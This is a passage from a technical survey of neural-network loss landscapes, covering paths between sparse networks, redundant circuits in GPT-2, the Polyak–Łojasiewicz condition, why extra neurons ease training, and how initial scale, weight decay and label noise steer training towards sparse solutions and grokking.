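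Evci's group then looked for a path between the two trained sparse networks. The straight line crossed a barrier as high as the loss of an untrained network. Curves with one or two trained control points lowered the barrier but did not remove it when every point on the curve kept the same mask. When all the weights could be nonzero, one control point was enough every time to find a path along which the loss decreased almost monotonically. Similarly, the one-neuron solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are separate until a second neuron connects them.

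Failed searches are weak evidence that no path exists, as the reruns of AutoNEB showed, but the result fits the success of methods that let deleted weights return during training. Kuznedelev's group found several loss barriers between the starting point and highly accurate sparse networks, and suggested that changing the mask during training is important for getting past them.

### Barriers between sparsity levels

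Each round of iterative pruning gives a sparser solution than the last. Saleem's group ran ten rounds with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, rewinding to step 2,000, and found a barrier in training loss between every pair of successive solutions. Paul and colleagues, in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, had found no barrier in test error between successive solutions, as long as both networks matched the dense network's accuracy. The two results are compatible because the loss can rise without changing many predicted classes.

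SGD can fail to reach a sparser solution even when no barrier is in the way. Saleem's group is therefore mistaken to infer that the barriers must exist because SGD would otherwise have gone straight to the sparser solution. In the four-weight example, the points (1 + t, ½, 1 − t, ½) all fit the data exactly. As t goes from 0 to 1, they form a straight line to (2, ½, 0, ½), where neuron 2 does nothing. There is no barrier along this line, but gradient descent started at t = 0 stays there because the gradient is zero.

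The barriers between these solutions are probably small. On a two-dimensional slice through weight space, Saleem's group found the solutions from all ten rounds of pruning in one connected low-loss region. A network trained with the final mask from new random starting weights ended up outside it. Adnan's group found only a small barrier in error between a dense network and its 90% sparse ticket, after correcting for how averaging weights shrinks a network's activations.

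### Several circuits in one network

A related question is whether a single trained network contains several different sparse subnetworks that do the same job. Interpretability researchers look for circuits, small sets of connections that perform a task while everything else is switched off. Finding a circuit is like finding a strong lottery ticket, except that the frozen weights come from training.

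In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested every possible circuit in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR. They found 85 that gave the right answer on all the validation data. They also found 3,209 such circuits in the last few layers, each with three neurons, of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. These counts overstate the variety, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another that is counted separately.

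Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits in GPT-2, a small language model, that could complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. After finding one circuit, they searched for another with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of about 32,500, and both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, which is 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits. Chen's group calls this close to chance, although two random selections of these sizes would share only about 46.

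Twenty such searches gave circuits of about 930 connections each, with only 11 common to all of them. Those 11 connections alone got over 90% of the sentences right, and just three got 86.7%. When the search could not use these three, it found no good circuit for the full task, but it did find good ones for each of the two orders in which the names can appear, taken separately. So the twenty circuits are probably better described as one small core with different additions, plus some real alternatives for parts of the task, than as many separate mechanisms.

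The number of circuits also depends on how closely they have to match the network. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when the circuits only had to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, and by 34% when they had to reproduce GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next token. We would expect this from counting equations, because matching a whole distribution imposes many more conditions per sentence.

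*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives similar evidence from three small language models. Yavuz replaced the activity of 12 chosen neurons to change a model's answer to a question, then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. This happened for 13 of the 15 questions where the model favoured its original answer by a small margin, but for only 4 of the 13 where the margin was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off between the two groups after seeing some of the data.

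Training language models to be sparse from the start gives smaller circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports circuits about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss, and removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually. Neither result shows that the circuits are unique. GPT-2 also failed at the name task when Chen's group removed any one of its circuits for that task, probably because this also removed the core that the circuits share.

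### Copies and different functions

Every sparse network has an enormous number of copies that compute the same function and differ only in the order of their hidden units. The separately pruned networks in the table give different outputs, so they are not copies of each other.

Some of the disagreement between separately pruned networks is noise from retraining, since tickets also disagree even though they share a mask, early weights and a basin. The first and last rows of the table show that tickets disagree about 20% as much as separately pruned networks on MNIST, 38% on CIFAR-10, 45% on CIFAR-100 and 55% on ImageNet. The remainder is a rough measure of how much separate training runs differ. On MNIST, the separately pruned networks disagree on 2.1% of images and could disagree on at most 3.4% given their error rates, so most of their mistakes are different.

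In these experiments, training one ticket repeatedly gives roughly the same function each time, while each new dense training run gives a different one. There are therefore at least as many different sparse functions as dense runs, and with five runs per setting nobody has come close to finding a repeat. The networks may still be close to one another. If SGD solutions share one basin after their hidden units are reordered, as has been conjectured, many of these networks are variations within a single low-loss region.

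## Why extra parameters make training easier

Pruning experiments suggest a good solution often needs few weights, but networks that start out that small usually train to a higher loss. The extra weights therefore seem to help gradient descent find a solution, even when they can be removed afterwards. The shape of the loss around the zero-loss set M explains part of this.

### Not convex, however close to a solution

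A function is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. Convex functions have no bad local minima, and many textbook proofs about gradient descent assume convexity, at least near the minimum. Assuming it near the minimum is usually reasonable for a network with fewer weights than equations, because the loss curves upwards in every direction around an isolated minimum.

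The loss is not convex near a point where M, the set of global minima, is curved. The minima of a convex function form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points, so if the loss were convex in some ball, the part of M inside the ball would be flat. In the four-weight example, the points (cos t, cos t, sin t, sin t) and (cos t, cos t, −sin t, −sin t) both fit exactly, but their midpoint has a loss of ½ sin⁴t. This is only about 0.00005 at t = 0.1, but it stays above zero as t shrinks and the two points approach (1, 1, 0, 0), so the loss is not convex in any ball around (1, 1, 0, 0).

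The Hessian also shows that the loss is not convex near M. Let e be the error u1·v1 + u2·v2 − 1. At a point (u1, v1, 0, 0), the loss has curvature e when u2 and v2 rise together and −e when one rises and the other falls. One of these is negative wherever e isn't zero, including at points arbitrarily close to M. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of an exact fit where the Jacobian J is not zero, if the matrix of second derivatives of at least one output has rank above 2N. In the example, that rank is 4 and 2N is 2.

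### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

Optimisation theory therefore uses a condition that allows curved sets of minima. The loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition on a region, with constant μ > 0, if

½|∇L(w)|² ≥ μ·L(w)

at every point of the region, where ∇L is the gradient. (If the lowest possible loss is not zero, one subtracts it from L(w).) The slope can only be small where the loss is small, so the region contains no saddles or bad local minima. Polyak and Łojasiewicz each published the condition in 1963, and it got its present name from a 2016 paper. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026), in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, look back on that work, which began as a search for the assumption that gives the simplest proof of fast convergence.

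The proof takes two lines. Suppose the curvature of the loss never exceeds β, and gradient descent uses the step size 1/β. Each step then lowers the loss by at least |∇L|²/(2β), and by the PL condition this is at least (μ/β)·L. So

L(after) ≤ (1 − μ/β)·L(before),

and after t steps the loss is at most (1 − μ/β)ᵗ times its starting value. This is linear convergence, a name that refers to the straight line one gets by plotting the logarithm of the loss. If β/μ is 100, the loss falls by at least 1% per step, and dividing it by a million takes at most about 1,375 steps.

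The proof does not assume that the downhill direction points toward the solution. Karimi and colleagues describe a function, which they call the "toilet flush", on which gradient descent converges linearly even though the downhill direction can point away from the solution.

Exact fits also help SGD, because each training example's gradient is zero at a point of M, so the noise from picking examples at random dies out as training approaches M. Liu and colleagues prove linear convergence for SGD under a local PL condition. *Optimal Asymptotic Rates for (Stochastic) Gradient Descent under the Local PL-Condition* (Kassing and Kruse, 2026) shows that gradient descent, and SGD with this kind of noise, eventually converge as fast as they would on a quadratic function with a single minimum.

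### Where the condition holds

The gradient of the loss is JᵀH(w), where H(w) is the list of errors. Let σ be the smallest of the N singular values of J, which means that Jᵀ never shrinks a list of errors by more than the factor σ. Since |H(w)|² = 2L(w),

½|∇L|² = ½|JᵀH(w)|² ≥ ½σ²|H(w)|² = σ²·L(w).

The PL condition therefore holds with μ = σ² wherever the smallest singular value is at least σ. In the four-weight example, the square of this singular value is u1² + v1² + u2² + v2². This sum is zero only at the origin, and it is at least 2 at every exact fit because u² + v² is never less than 2uv.

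Cooper's theorem requires J to have rank N on M. This argument requires more, that σ stay above a positive constant over a whole region. With fewer weights than equations, σ is zero everywhere and the argument does not apply. The condition on σ is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if the equation x + y + z = 1 is listed again as 2x + 2y + 2z = 2, J has rank 1 instead of 2, so σ is zero, but the loss still satisfies the PL condition.

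Belkin expects, from a parameter count, that the points where J loses rank form a set with D − N + 1 fewer dimensions than weight space. This correctly gives a single point for the four-weight example. For the MNIST network with 1,000 hidden neurons, it gives 195,011 fewer dimensions, which is too many. If 249 neurons have zero output weights, their incoming weights don't affect the output, so at most 599,545 columns of J can be nonzero, fewer than the 600,000 equations. Setting those 2,490 output weights to zero is therefore enough to make J lose rank. The set where J loses rank still has zero volume, but it contains every version of the network with 249 or more neurons deleted.

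The same calculation shows one way in which extra neurons help. In a network with one hidden layer, adding a neuron adds columns to J and leaves the others as they were, and extra columns can never lower σ. They can also raise β, so the ratio β/μ need not improve. Liu and colleagues cite a bound for the case where J is a matrix of independent random numbers. The average of the natural logarithm of (largest singular value / smallest singular value)² is below

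2·log(D/(D − N + 1)) + 5.

With 600,000 equations, this is about 31.6 when D equals N, 7.8 with 795,010 weights and 6.4 with 1.2 million. Real Jacobians are not random in this way, but the example shows how much a modest number of extra weights can matter.

### Training only has to stay in a good region

The PL condition only needs to hold along the path that training takes. Under gradient flow, if the smallest singular value is at least σ along the path, the path has length at most |H(w₀)|/σ, where H(w₀) is the error at the starting point w₀. In the four-weight example, the error at (2, 0, 0, 0) is −1, and the smallest singular value is at least 1 within distance 1 of that point. A path starting there therefore has length at most 1 and stays within that ball. It ends at an exact fit about 0.49 from the start. Liu and colleagues prove a version for gradient descent with finite steps, which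 needs a larger ball. In both versions, if the PL condition holds on a large enough ball, the ball must contain an exact fit.

The ball provably exists for very wide networks. With standard random starting weights, σ starts above a positive constant, provided the data are not degenerate. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) assumes, for example, that no training input is a multiple of another. The second derivatives of the outputs shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the width, so J hardly changes inside a ball of fixed radius R. Each weight moves only slightly, but there are so many that together they can fit the data.

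The theorem requires a width that grows like R^(6h+2), where h is the number of hidden layers. Doubling R multiplies the required width by 256 for one hidden layer and by about a million for three. The proof also assumes twice-differentiable activations, though Liu and colleagues expect the result to hold for ReLU networks.

### What the condition implies about the minima

The argument also works in reverse. Rebjock and Boumal (2024), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, prove that if a loss has continuous second derivatives and satisfies the PL condition near a minimum, the minima around that point form a manifold. The loss also has curvature at least μ in every direction perpendicular to the manifold. Two other conditions are equivalent to these, up to small changes in the constants:

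- the size of the gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the distance to the nearest minimum;
- the loss grows at least as fast as a fixed multiple of the square of that distance.

The PL condition must therefore fail near every singular point of M. With one neuron and label 0, the loss is ½u²v² and M is a cross. If training starts with u = v, both weights shrink together, and after a long time t under gradient flow the loss is about 1/(8t²). Reducing the loss by a factor of 100 therefore multiplies the elapsed time by ten, whereas under the PL condition it would add at most a fixed amount of time. The theorem does not hold without continuous second derivatives. Rebjock and Boumal's counterexample x²y²/(x² + y²) satisfies the PL condition everywhere and its minima form a cross, but its second derivatives are not continuous at the origin.

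The global version is much more restrictive. *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares* (Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock, 2026) shows that if a function has derivatives of every order and satisfies the PL condition everywhere with one constant μ, then up to an additive constant it is a sum of squares |φ(w)|², where the Jacobian of φ has full rank at every point. The function's minima form one connected manifold that is contractible, meaning that one can shrink it continuously to a point without leaving it. The minima can therefore form a line or a plane, but not a circle.

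If a loss satisfies the PL condition everywhere, gradient flow moves every point of weight space to a minimum, and the endpoint depends continuously on the starting point. Weight space is connected and has no holes, so the set of minima must also be connected and have no holes. It also cannot be compact (closed and bounded) unless it is a single point. In the four-weight example, the minima under weight decay form a circle, so the penalised loss cannot satisfy the PL condition everywhere.

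Without weight decay, M in the four-weight example is unbounded, but it has a hole. Let a = (u1 + v1)/2 and b = (u2 + v2)/2, and let c and d be the corresponding half-differences. The equation for M becomes

a² + b² = 1 + c² + d²,

so the point (a, b) always stays at least 1 away from (0, 0). The loop (cos t, cos t, sin t, sin t), with t from 0 to 2π, takes (a, b) once around the origin. Shrinking the loop to a point would drag (a, b) across the origin, which is impossible on M.

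Even without the theorem, this loss is clearly not globally PL, because at the origin its gradient is zero and its value is ½. By the theorem, no other smooth loss with the same minima can be globally PL either. The one-neuron solution set u·v = 1 cannot be the set of minima of such a loss for a simpler reason, which is that it has two pieces.

### How far real networks meet the condition

Karimi and colleagues state that standard training losses for neural networks cannot satisfy the PL condition everywhere, because they have critical points that are not global minima. The condition may still hold locally, but the evidence that it does so for practical networks is limited. The theorems for very wide networks describe training in which J barely changes, while practical networks often change a lot. *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) proves fast convergence in local regions for networks of finite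 width, but it assumes that J stays well conditioned there. It presents this assumption as one sufficient condition, not as a general explanation.

Many practical networks have fewer weights than equations. For these, Liu and colleagues suggest requiring the PL inequality only where the loss is above some ε. Gradient descent then reaches a loss of ε at a linear rate, whatever the landscape looks like below ε. They conjecture that many large networks behave like this until training stops.

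Even where the condition holds, μ can be tiny, an objection Francis Bach raised in 2015, before the paper by Karimi and colleagues came out. If μ/β is 10⁻⁸, the guarantee is only that the loss halves within about 69 million steps. Nesterov's accelerated method normally reduces the number of steps on such problems from roughly β/μ to its square root. According to Karimi and colleagues, Yue and colleagues proved in 2023 that the PL condition alone is not enough for this speed-up, though later work recovers it close to a solution when the second derivatives are continuous.

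### Many lottery tickets

These theorems explain little about moderately wide networks, where extra neurons already make training much more reliable. The popular explanation comes from the conjecture that Frankle and Carbin attached to the lottery ticket hypothesis. A wide network contains more small subnetworks than a narrow one, so it is more likely to have one that starts with weights from which it can learn the task.

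Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, collected more than 30 quotations that repeat this explanation, some of them treating it as established. They tested two assumptions behind it: that one winning subnetwork is enough for the whole network to succeed, and that subnetworks succeed or fail independently. (They use "overparameterised" for networks wider than the task requires. Their test networks had far fewer weights than equations.)

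The labels in the first test came from a network with four ReLU neurons, so a network with four neurons can fit them exactly. Training at that width reached an exact fit from seven of 100 random starts. Martinelli and colleagues then copied each of these winning starts into a larger network and drew the extra neurons' starting weights at random, 30 times per winning start. With one extra neuron, only about 65% of runs succeeded, so including a winning start does not guarantee success.

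All neurons respond to the same error, so what one neuron learns depends on the others. Suppose neuron 1 of the four-weight example starts at (0.1, 0.1). On its own, it grows to (1, 1) and fits the data. If neuron 2 starts at (3, 3), the prediction is too high, so both neurons shrink, and neuron 1 ends near (0.03, 0.03). The network still fits the data here, but such interference can make training fail when the neurons have to learn different things.

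In the second test, Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,000 networks at each width from four to seven neurons, again on labels from a four-neuron network. A network of width five contains five groups of four neurons, a network of width six contains 15, and a network of width seven contains 35. If each group were an independent ticket, training would fail only when every group failed. The measured failure rate fell far more slowly with width than this predicts. Counting subnetworks by weights instead of neurons makes the prediction even worse, because a network of width five then contains 455 of them.

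The table shows what different kinds of ticket would predict if, for illustration, 90% of four-neuron networks failed.

| Hidden neurons | Every group of four is a ticket | Every neuron is a ticket, and four must win | Only groups that share no neurons are tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 72% | 88% |
| 6 | 21% | 53% | 85% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 37% | 83% |

The measured failure rates lay between the predictions of the last two columns. This comparison is the most favourable to the lottery view. A wide network makes several partly independent attempts, but their number grows roughly in proportion to its width, not to the number of possible subnetworks. Martinelli and colleagues constructed the two versions behind these predictions themselves, and note that nobody they quote had proposed them.

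Winning tickets are also fairly robust in practice. In a six-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, restoring half of the deleted weights at random values did not harm the tickets and often helped slightly. To damage them, Martinelli and colleagues had to choose the new weights so that the first training step pushed the ticket as nearly as possible in the wrong direction. That disproves the claim that a winning ticket always wins, but in ordinary training the starting weights are random.

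### New directions of escape

Martinelli and colleagues prefer a different explanation, based on results by Fukumizu and Amari from 2000. Splitting a neuron can turn a bad local minimum into a saddle, so a wider network can often escape minima where a narrower one would get stuck. Martinelli and colleagues call the new downhill directions escape dimensions.

In one demonstration, a three-neuron network trained to match a four-neuron network got stuck at a loss of about 0.0001. Martinelli and colleagues went back to its starting weights, split one neuron into two nearly identical copies and trained again. The wider network followed almost the same path until it came close to the old minimum, where the two copies separated and the loss fell until the network had recovered the original four neurons. When they widened a different stuck network from four neurons to five, it also escaped, but then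 got stuck at another local minimum with a lower loss.

Networks trained to imitate a digit classifier with 30 hidden neurons show the same trend. When they were only slightly wider than necessary, the 50 networks trained at each width fell into two groups, a few with low loss and many with higher loss. As the width increased, the low-loss group grew and the loss of the other group gradually fell.

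The four-weight example shows how much one extra downhill direction can help. With a single neuron, the loss is ½(u·v − 1)², and at the origin it falls only if u and v both increase or both decrease. Training that starts with u + v = 0 converges to the origin, and training that starts with u + v close to zero spends a long time near it. If u and v come from a normal distribution with variance 1, u + v is within 0.01 of zero in about 1 start in 180. With two neurons there are two independent downhill directions, so training is slowed this much only if both neurons have sums that small, which happens in about 1 start in 31,000.

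The two explanations coincide here. Near the origin the error is close to −1 whatever the neurons do, so each neuron grows or shrinks independently, and one that grows is enough. This is probably why the lottery explanation works best in theories where neurons hardly interact, such as when the starting weights are tiny or each neuron responds to separate inputs. The escape-direction explanation covers more cases, but it doesn't predict how often training fails at a given width. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the usual lottery explanation but only qualitative support for the escape-direction explanation.

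### Splitting neurons can even out the curvature

Extra neurons can also speed up training near a solution. The rate of training there depends on the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest positive curvature of the loss. In *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) work out how splitting neurons changes this ratio at an exact fit. Like Martinelli and colleagues, they call a network overparameterised if it is wider than its task requires.

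Splitting a neuron into m copies, each with the original incoming weights and 1/m of the output weight, changes the positive curvatures in the same way as rescaling the original weights. The equivalent rescaling divides the curvature along the incoming weights by m and multiplies the curvature along the output weight by m. Numerical analysts call such a rescaling diagonal preconditioning and use it to speed up slow calculations. Adaptive training methods such as Adam do something similar by giving each weight its own step size.

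A single neuron with u = ½ and v = 2 fits u·v = 1, and the trace of the Hessian there is u² + v² = 4.25. Splitting the neuron into m copies, each with u = ½ and v = 2/m, changes the trace to m/4 + 4/m. This is 2.5 for two copies and 2 for four, then rises again, returning to 4.25 at 16 copies. If the original network has no flat directions at its minimum, an even split leaves the product of the positive curvatures unchanged. Lowering the trace, which is their sum, then makes them more equal on average, although the condition number depends only on the largest and smallest and may not improve.

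In a test with a two-neuron network and a trained three-neuron copy of it, the measured curvatures matched the predicted ones to within 0.2%. In larger experiments, Sareen and colleagues trained networks of increasing width to imitate a smaller one. With both SGD and Adam, the condition number, the largest curvature and the number of training steps all fell as width grew. Conditioning also improved with width in convolutional networks that learned CIFAR-10 directly and could not fit all their training data, a case the theory doesn't cover.

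The theorem proves only that better-conditioned solutions exist, and a wide network also has worse ones. For example, splitting the neuron above into two copies with output weights 12 and −10 leaves the function unchanged but gives a Hessian trace of 244.5. Training seems to avoid such solutions, since the average trained network in these experiments was nearly as well conditioned as the best one. The experiments don't separate the effect of splitting from the other benefits of width, such as the extra columns in J.

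## Which solution training reaches, and when it is sparse

Sparse solutions, where they exist, make up a tiny part of the zero-loss set M. In the four-weight example, M has three dimensions, while the solutions in which both weights of neuron 2 are zero form a curve. Gradient descent from a random starting point has zero probability of ending exactly on that curve. To reach the curve, training needs something that pushes the weights along M as well as towards it.

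Near M, the gradient of the loss barely moves the weights along M. Musat proves that, in a bounded region without singular points, the gradient becomes perpendicular to M as the weights approach it. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and any direction along M is at most a constant times the distance to M. The weights' position along M therefore depends on their starting values, weight decay, the noise in the updates and the step size.

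The four-weight example can't separate these influences well, because its two neurons are interchangeable. Doubling one product breaks the tie:

prediction = u1·v1 + 2·u2·v2, with target 1.

Neuron 2 can now fit the example with smaller weights, but the prediction is also twice as sensitive to changes in those weights, so the loss curves more steeply in their directions. On M, the trace of the Hessian is u1² + v1² + 4(u2² + v2²).

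| Sparse solution (u1, v1, u2, v2) | Sum of squared weights | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1/√2, 1/√2) | 1 | 4 |

The solution that uses only neuron 1 has the lowest trace anywhere on M, and the solution that uses only neuron 2 has the smallest weights. (Each ties with the solution obtained by flipping the signs of both of that neuron's weights.) So a force that lowers the trace and a force that shrinks the weights lead to two different sparse networks. In the original example, the trace and the size of the weights are the same quantity, and it doesn't distinguish a sparse solution from one that uses both neurons equally.

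### The scale of the starting weights

The weighted variant is a small diagonal linear network, which computes a linear function of its input x with coefficients βⱼ = uⱼ·vⱼ. Training the weights uⱼ and vⱼ differs from training the coefficients directly because the weights multiply each other. The variant's single input is (1, 2), and an exact fit needs β₁ + 2β₂ = 1.

Woodworth and colleagues showed in 2020 that the starting scale determines which exact fit gradient flow reaches, a result that Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, build on. If all coefficients start at zero and the weights start at scale α, the flow ends at the exact fit with the smallest value of

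¼ Σⱼ [βⱼ·arcsinh(βⱼ/2α²) − √(βⱼ² + 4α⁴)].

For very small α, this is roughly proportional to Σ|βⱼ|, an ℓ1 penalty, which tends to give sparse coefficients. For very large α, it behaves like Σβⱼ², which spreads the weight over all the coefficients.

The variant can be solved by hand from the starting point (s, 0, s, 0). Gradient flow multiplies u1 + v1 by a factor G and divides u1 − v1 by G. It does the same to u2 + v2 and u2 − v2 with the factor G². So β1 = s²(G² − G⁻²)/4 and β2 = s²(G⁴ − G⁻⁴)/4, where G is the value that fits the training data.

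| Starting scale s | Share of the prediction from neuron 1 | Share from neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.810 |
| 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.965 |
| 0.01 | 0.0035 | 0.9965 |

When training starts from small weights, neuron 2 grows at twice the rate of neuron 1 and fits the target before neuron 1 has grown much. Smaller initial weights make training slower, because it starts closer to the saddle point at the origin and takes longer to leave it. Starting small also doesn't single out one neuron when several grow at the same rate. In the original example, training from (0.01, 0.01, 0.005, 0.005) ends near (0.89, 0.89, 0.45, 0.45), where both neurons still contribute to the output.

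Pesme's group proves that SGD noise acts like a smaller starting scale. For a continuous-time model of SGD, the scale α for coefficient j is replaced by

α·exp(−2γ·sⱼ·∫L),

where γ is the step size, sⱼ is the average square of input coordinate j and ∫L is the loss added up over the whole of training. The longer the loss stays high, the sparser the solution. In their experiment with 40 examples, 100 coordinates and a target with five nonzero coefficients, SGD generalised better than gradient descent across the starting scales they plotted.

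This noise affects training only until it reaches M. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) describes the bias of SGD as an extra term in the loss that measures how much the gradient varies between small batches. Under squared error this variation is zero at exact fits, so the term doesn't favour one point of M over another.

### Weight decay

Weight decay continues to change the weights after the loss has reached zero. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir study gradient flow with a small penalty λ on general losses, assuming the unpenalised flow converges. Training first follows the unpenalised flow to a manifold of critical points. Then, at times of order 1/λ, it drifts along the manifold in the direction that reduces the squared norm of the weights fastest. Musat independently reached a similar result for M.

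In the weighted variant, this drift leads to neuron 2, whose solution has a squared norm of 1, compared with 2 for neuron 1's. Near that solution, the weights of neuron 1 shrink at rate λ. With λ = 0.0001 and a step size of 0.01, they fall by a factor of e every million steps. For small λ, the weights of neuron 1 are exactly zero at the penalised minimum and the prediction is 1 − λ, so the solution is truly sparse but slightly less accurate.

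Weight decay produces sparsity here because it acts as an ℓ1 penalty on the products of weights. In a plain linear model, it makes the solution less sparse. Musat trains the model w1·x1 + w2·x2 on a single example with inputs x1 = x2 = 1 and target 2, starting from (w1, w2) = (−1, 1). Minimising the loss first moves the weights to about (0, 2), which has one nonzero weight. Weight decay then moves them to about (1, 1), which has two.

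### Grokking

Musat's toy model also shows grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. The weights (0, 2) give the right answer for 1 + 1 but wrong answers for most other sums, while (1, 1) adds any two numbers. The training loss becomes very low after about 10 steps, but the test loss takes a few hundred. Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in a two-layer transformer learning modular arithmetic, where sums wrap around as on a clock face.

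On this account, grokking is the slow reduction of the weights along M. Musat tested this on addition modulo 37 with a network of 512 hidden neurons. Training on 70% of the data gives about 18,200 equations for 37,888 weights, so the network is overparameterised in the strict sense. Musat replaced normal training with steps that each moved the first layer in the direction the theory predicts and recalculated the output weights to keep the fit exact. Test accuracy was at chance for the first 500 steps and perfect after about 2,000. Since the training loss was zero throughout, the improvement came entirely from movement along M. The experiment covers only squared error and a network with one hidden layer.

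In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) argue that weight decay is a secondary factor in grokking. One region of weight space has low training loss and another has low validation loss. Grokking requires these regions to overlap only partly, so that training can reach low training loss long before low validation loss. If the regions coincide, no choice of weight decay or step size can produce this delay.

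Their main evidence is an experiment in which grokking did not appear. Addition modulo 97 has 9,409 ordered pairs, and the standard experiment trains on a random half. Tian's group instead kept (a, b) and (b, a) on the same side of the split and changed nothing else. Validation accuracy stayed low across ten runs with different splits. Grokking gradually returned as they lowered the share of pairs kept together from 100% towards 70%. A likely reason is that the network sees at least one order of about three quarters of the unordered pairs when trained on a random split, but only half when trained on the symmetric split.

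The two accounts are compatible. Weight decay can explain how the weights keep moving after the fit, and the overlap of the regions determines whether that movement can reach a solution that generalises. The failed case shows that weight decay alone is not enough. The evidence that misalignment is the root cause is weaker, because nobody can measure the volume of these regions directly. Tian's group inferred the regions' alignment from how training ended under many combinations of step size and weight decay.

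### Noise in the labels

Label noise, unlike ordinary SGD noise, doesn't vanish on M. At each step, training picks an example and adds a fresh random error, +δ or −δ, to its label. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, work out where this leads when the step size η is very small. The argument has four steps, with the Hessian taken for the loss averaged over examples:

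1. On M, a noisy step moves the weights by ηδ times the gradient of one output, which is perpendicular to M. Both signs are equally likely, so the average movement is zero.
2. The loss pulls the weights back. In a direction with curvature h, a displacement z becomes (1 − ηh)z plus noise with variance η²δ²h. These two effects balance when z has a variance of about ηδ²/2, whatever the value of h.
3. The weights therefore jitter around M by the same amount in every steep direction, which raises the average loss by ½·Σh·(ηδ²/2), or (ηδ²/4) times the Hessian trace.
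4. This extra loss is smaller where the trace is smaller. On average, each step moves the weights along M by −(η²δ²/4) times the gradient of the trace.

The weights reach M in on the order of 1/η steps, but drifting along it takes on the order of 1/η². Blanc and colleagues found this drift in 2020 and proved it for about η^(−1.6) steps, during which the weights hardly move along M. Li, Wang and Arora extended the analysis to 1/η² steps and to any kind of noise, in the limit of small η.

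In the weighted variant the drift leads to neuron 1, which has a trace of 2 against 4. This can be checked directly. Let ε be the prediction minus the noisy label. Each step multiplies u1 + v1 by 1 − ηε and u2 + v2 by 1 − 2ηε, and

1 − 2ηε = (1 − ηε)² − η²ε².

Near (1, 1, 0, 0), neuron 1 has to keep fitting the data, so the factors that multiply u1 + v1 at each step have a product of about 1 over many steps. The factors for u2 + v2 then have a product below 1, which shrinks that sum by a fraction of about η²δ² per step on average. With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, it shrinks by a factor of e every million steps. In the original example, both sums are multiplied by the same factor at every step, so their ratio never changes and label noise can't switch either neuron off.

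When weight decay and label noise act together, the weights drift towards a low value of λ·(sum of squared weights) + (ηδ²/4)·(Hessian trace). This quantity is 2λ + ηδ²/2 for the solution on neuron 1 and λ + ηδ² for the one on neuron 2. The solution on neuron 2, which weight decay favours, therefore has the lower value if λ is above ηδ²/2, which is 0.00005 for these values of η and δ. Below that threshold, the solution on neuron 1, which label noise favours, has the lower value.

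Other kinds of noise lead training to different solutions. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (2024) finds that small-batch noise, label noise and dropout (switching off random neurons during training) act on different time scales. When the noise is equally strong in every direction, the weights wander randomly along M while drifting towards a smaller product of the positive curvatures.

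The direction of the label noise can determine how two layers divide the scaling of a signal. *Learning the identity* (2026) trains a linear network with two effective layers to copy its input, with label noise that is weaker in one direction. If the noise variance in that direction is 0.0001, theory predicts that the first layer shrinks signals there to a tenth of their size and the second magnifies them tenfold. The trained networks came close to this. With no noise in that direction, the objective has no minimum on M, and the first layer drifts towards removing those signals entirely.

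### Recovering a sparse target

Li, Wang and Arora use diagonal linear networks to show that this drift can lead to a sparse target. Their network has d input coordinates and D = 2d weights, and computes a linear function with coefficients βⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ². The labels come from a linear function with only κ nonzero coefficients. If every input coordinate is 1 or −1, the Hessian trace is four times the sum of the squared weights, so label noise and weight decay favour the same solutions. The exact fit with the smallest Σ|βⱼ| has the lowest trace on M. By standard results on sparse recovery, this fit is the target once the number of examples is on the order of κ·ln D.

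Label-noise SGD provably reaches the sparse solution from almost any starting point, including large ones, if the step size is small enough and training lasts long enough. Gradient descent from a very large start needs on the order of d examples, because its weights barely change relative to their size and the network behaves like an ordinary linear model. For Gaussian inputs and n examples, its expected error is at least (1 − n/d) times the target's squared norm. With d = 10,000 and κ = 50, κ·ln D is about 500, and at 500 examples that factor is still 95%.

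Labels from a sparse function are exceptional, so this doesn't contradict the rule that generic labels need at least N nonzero weights.

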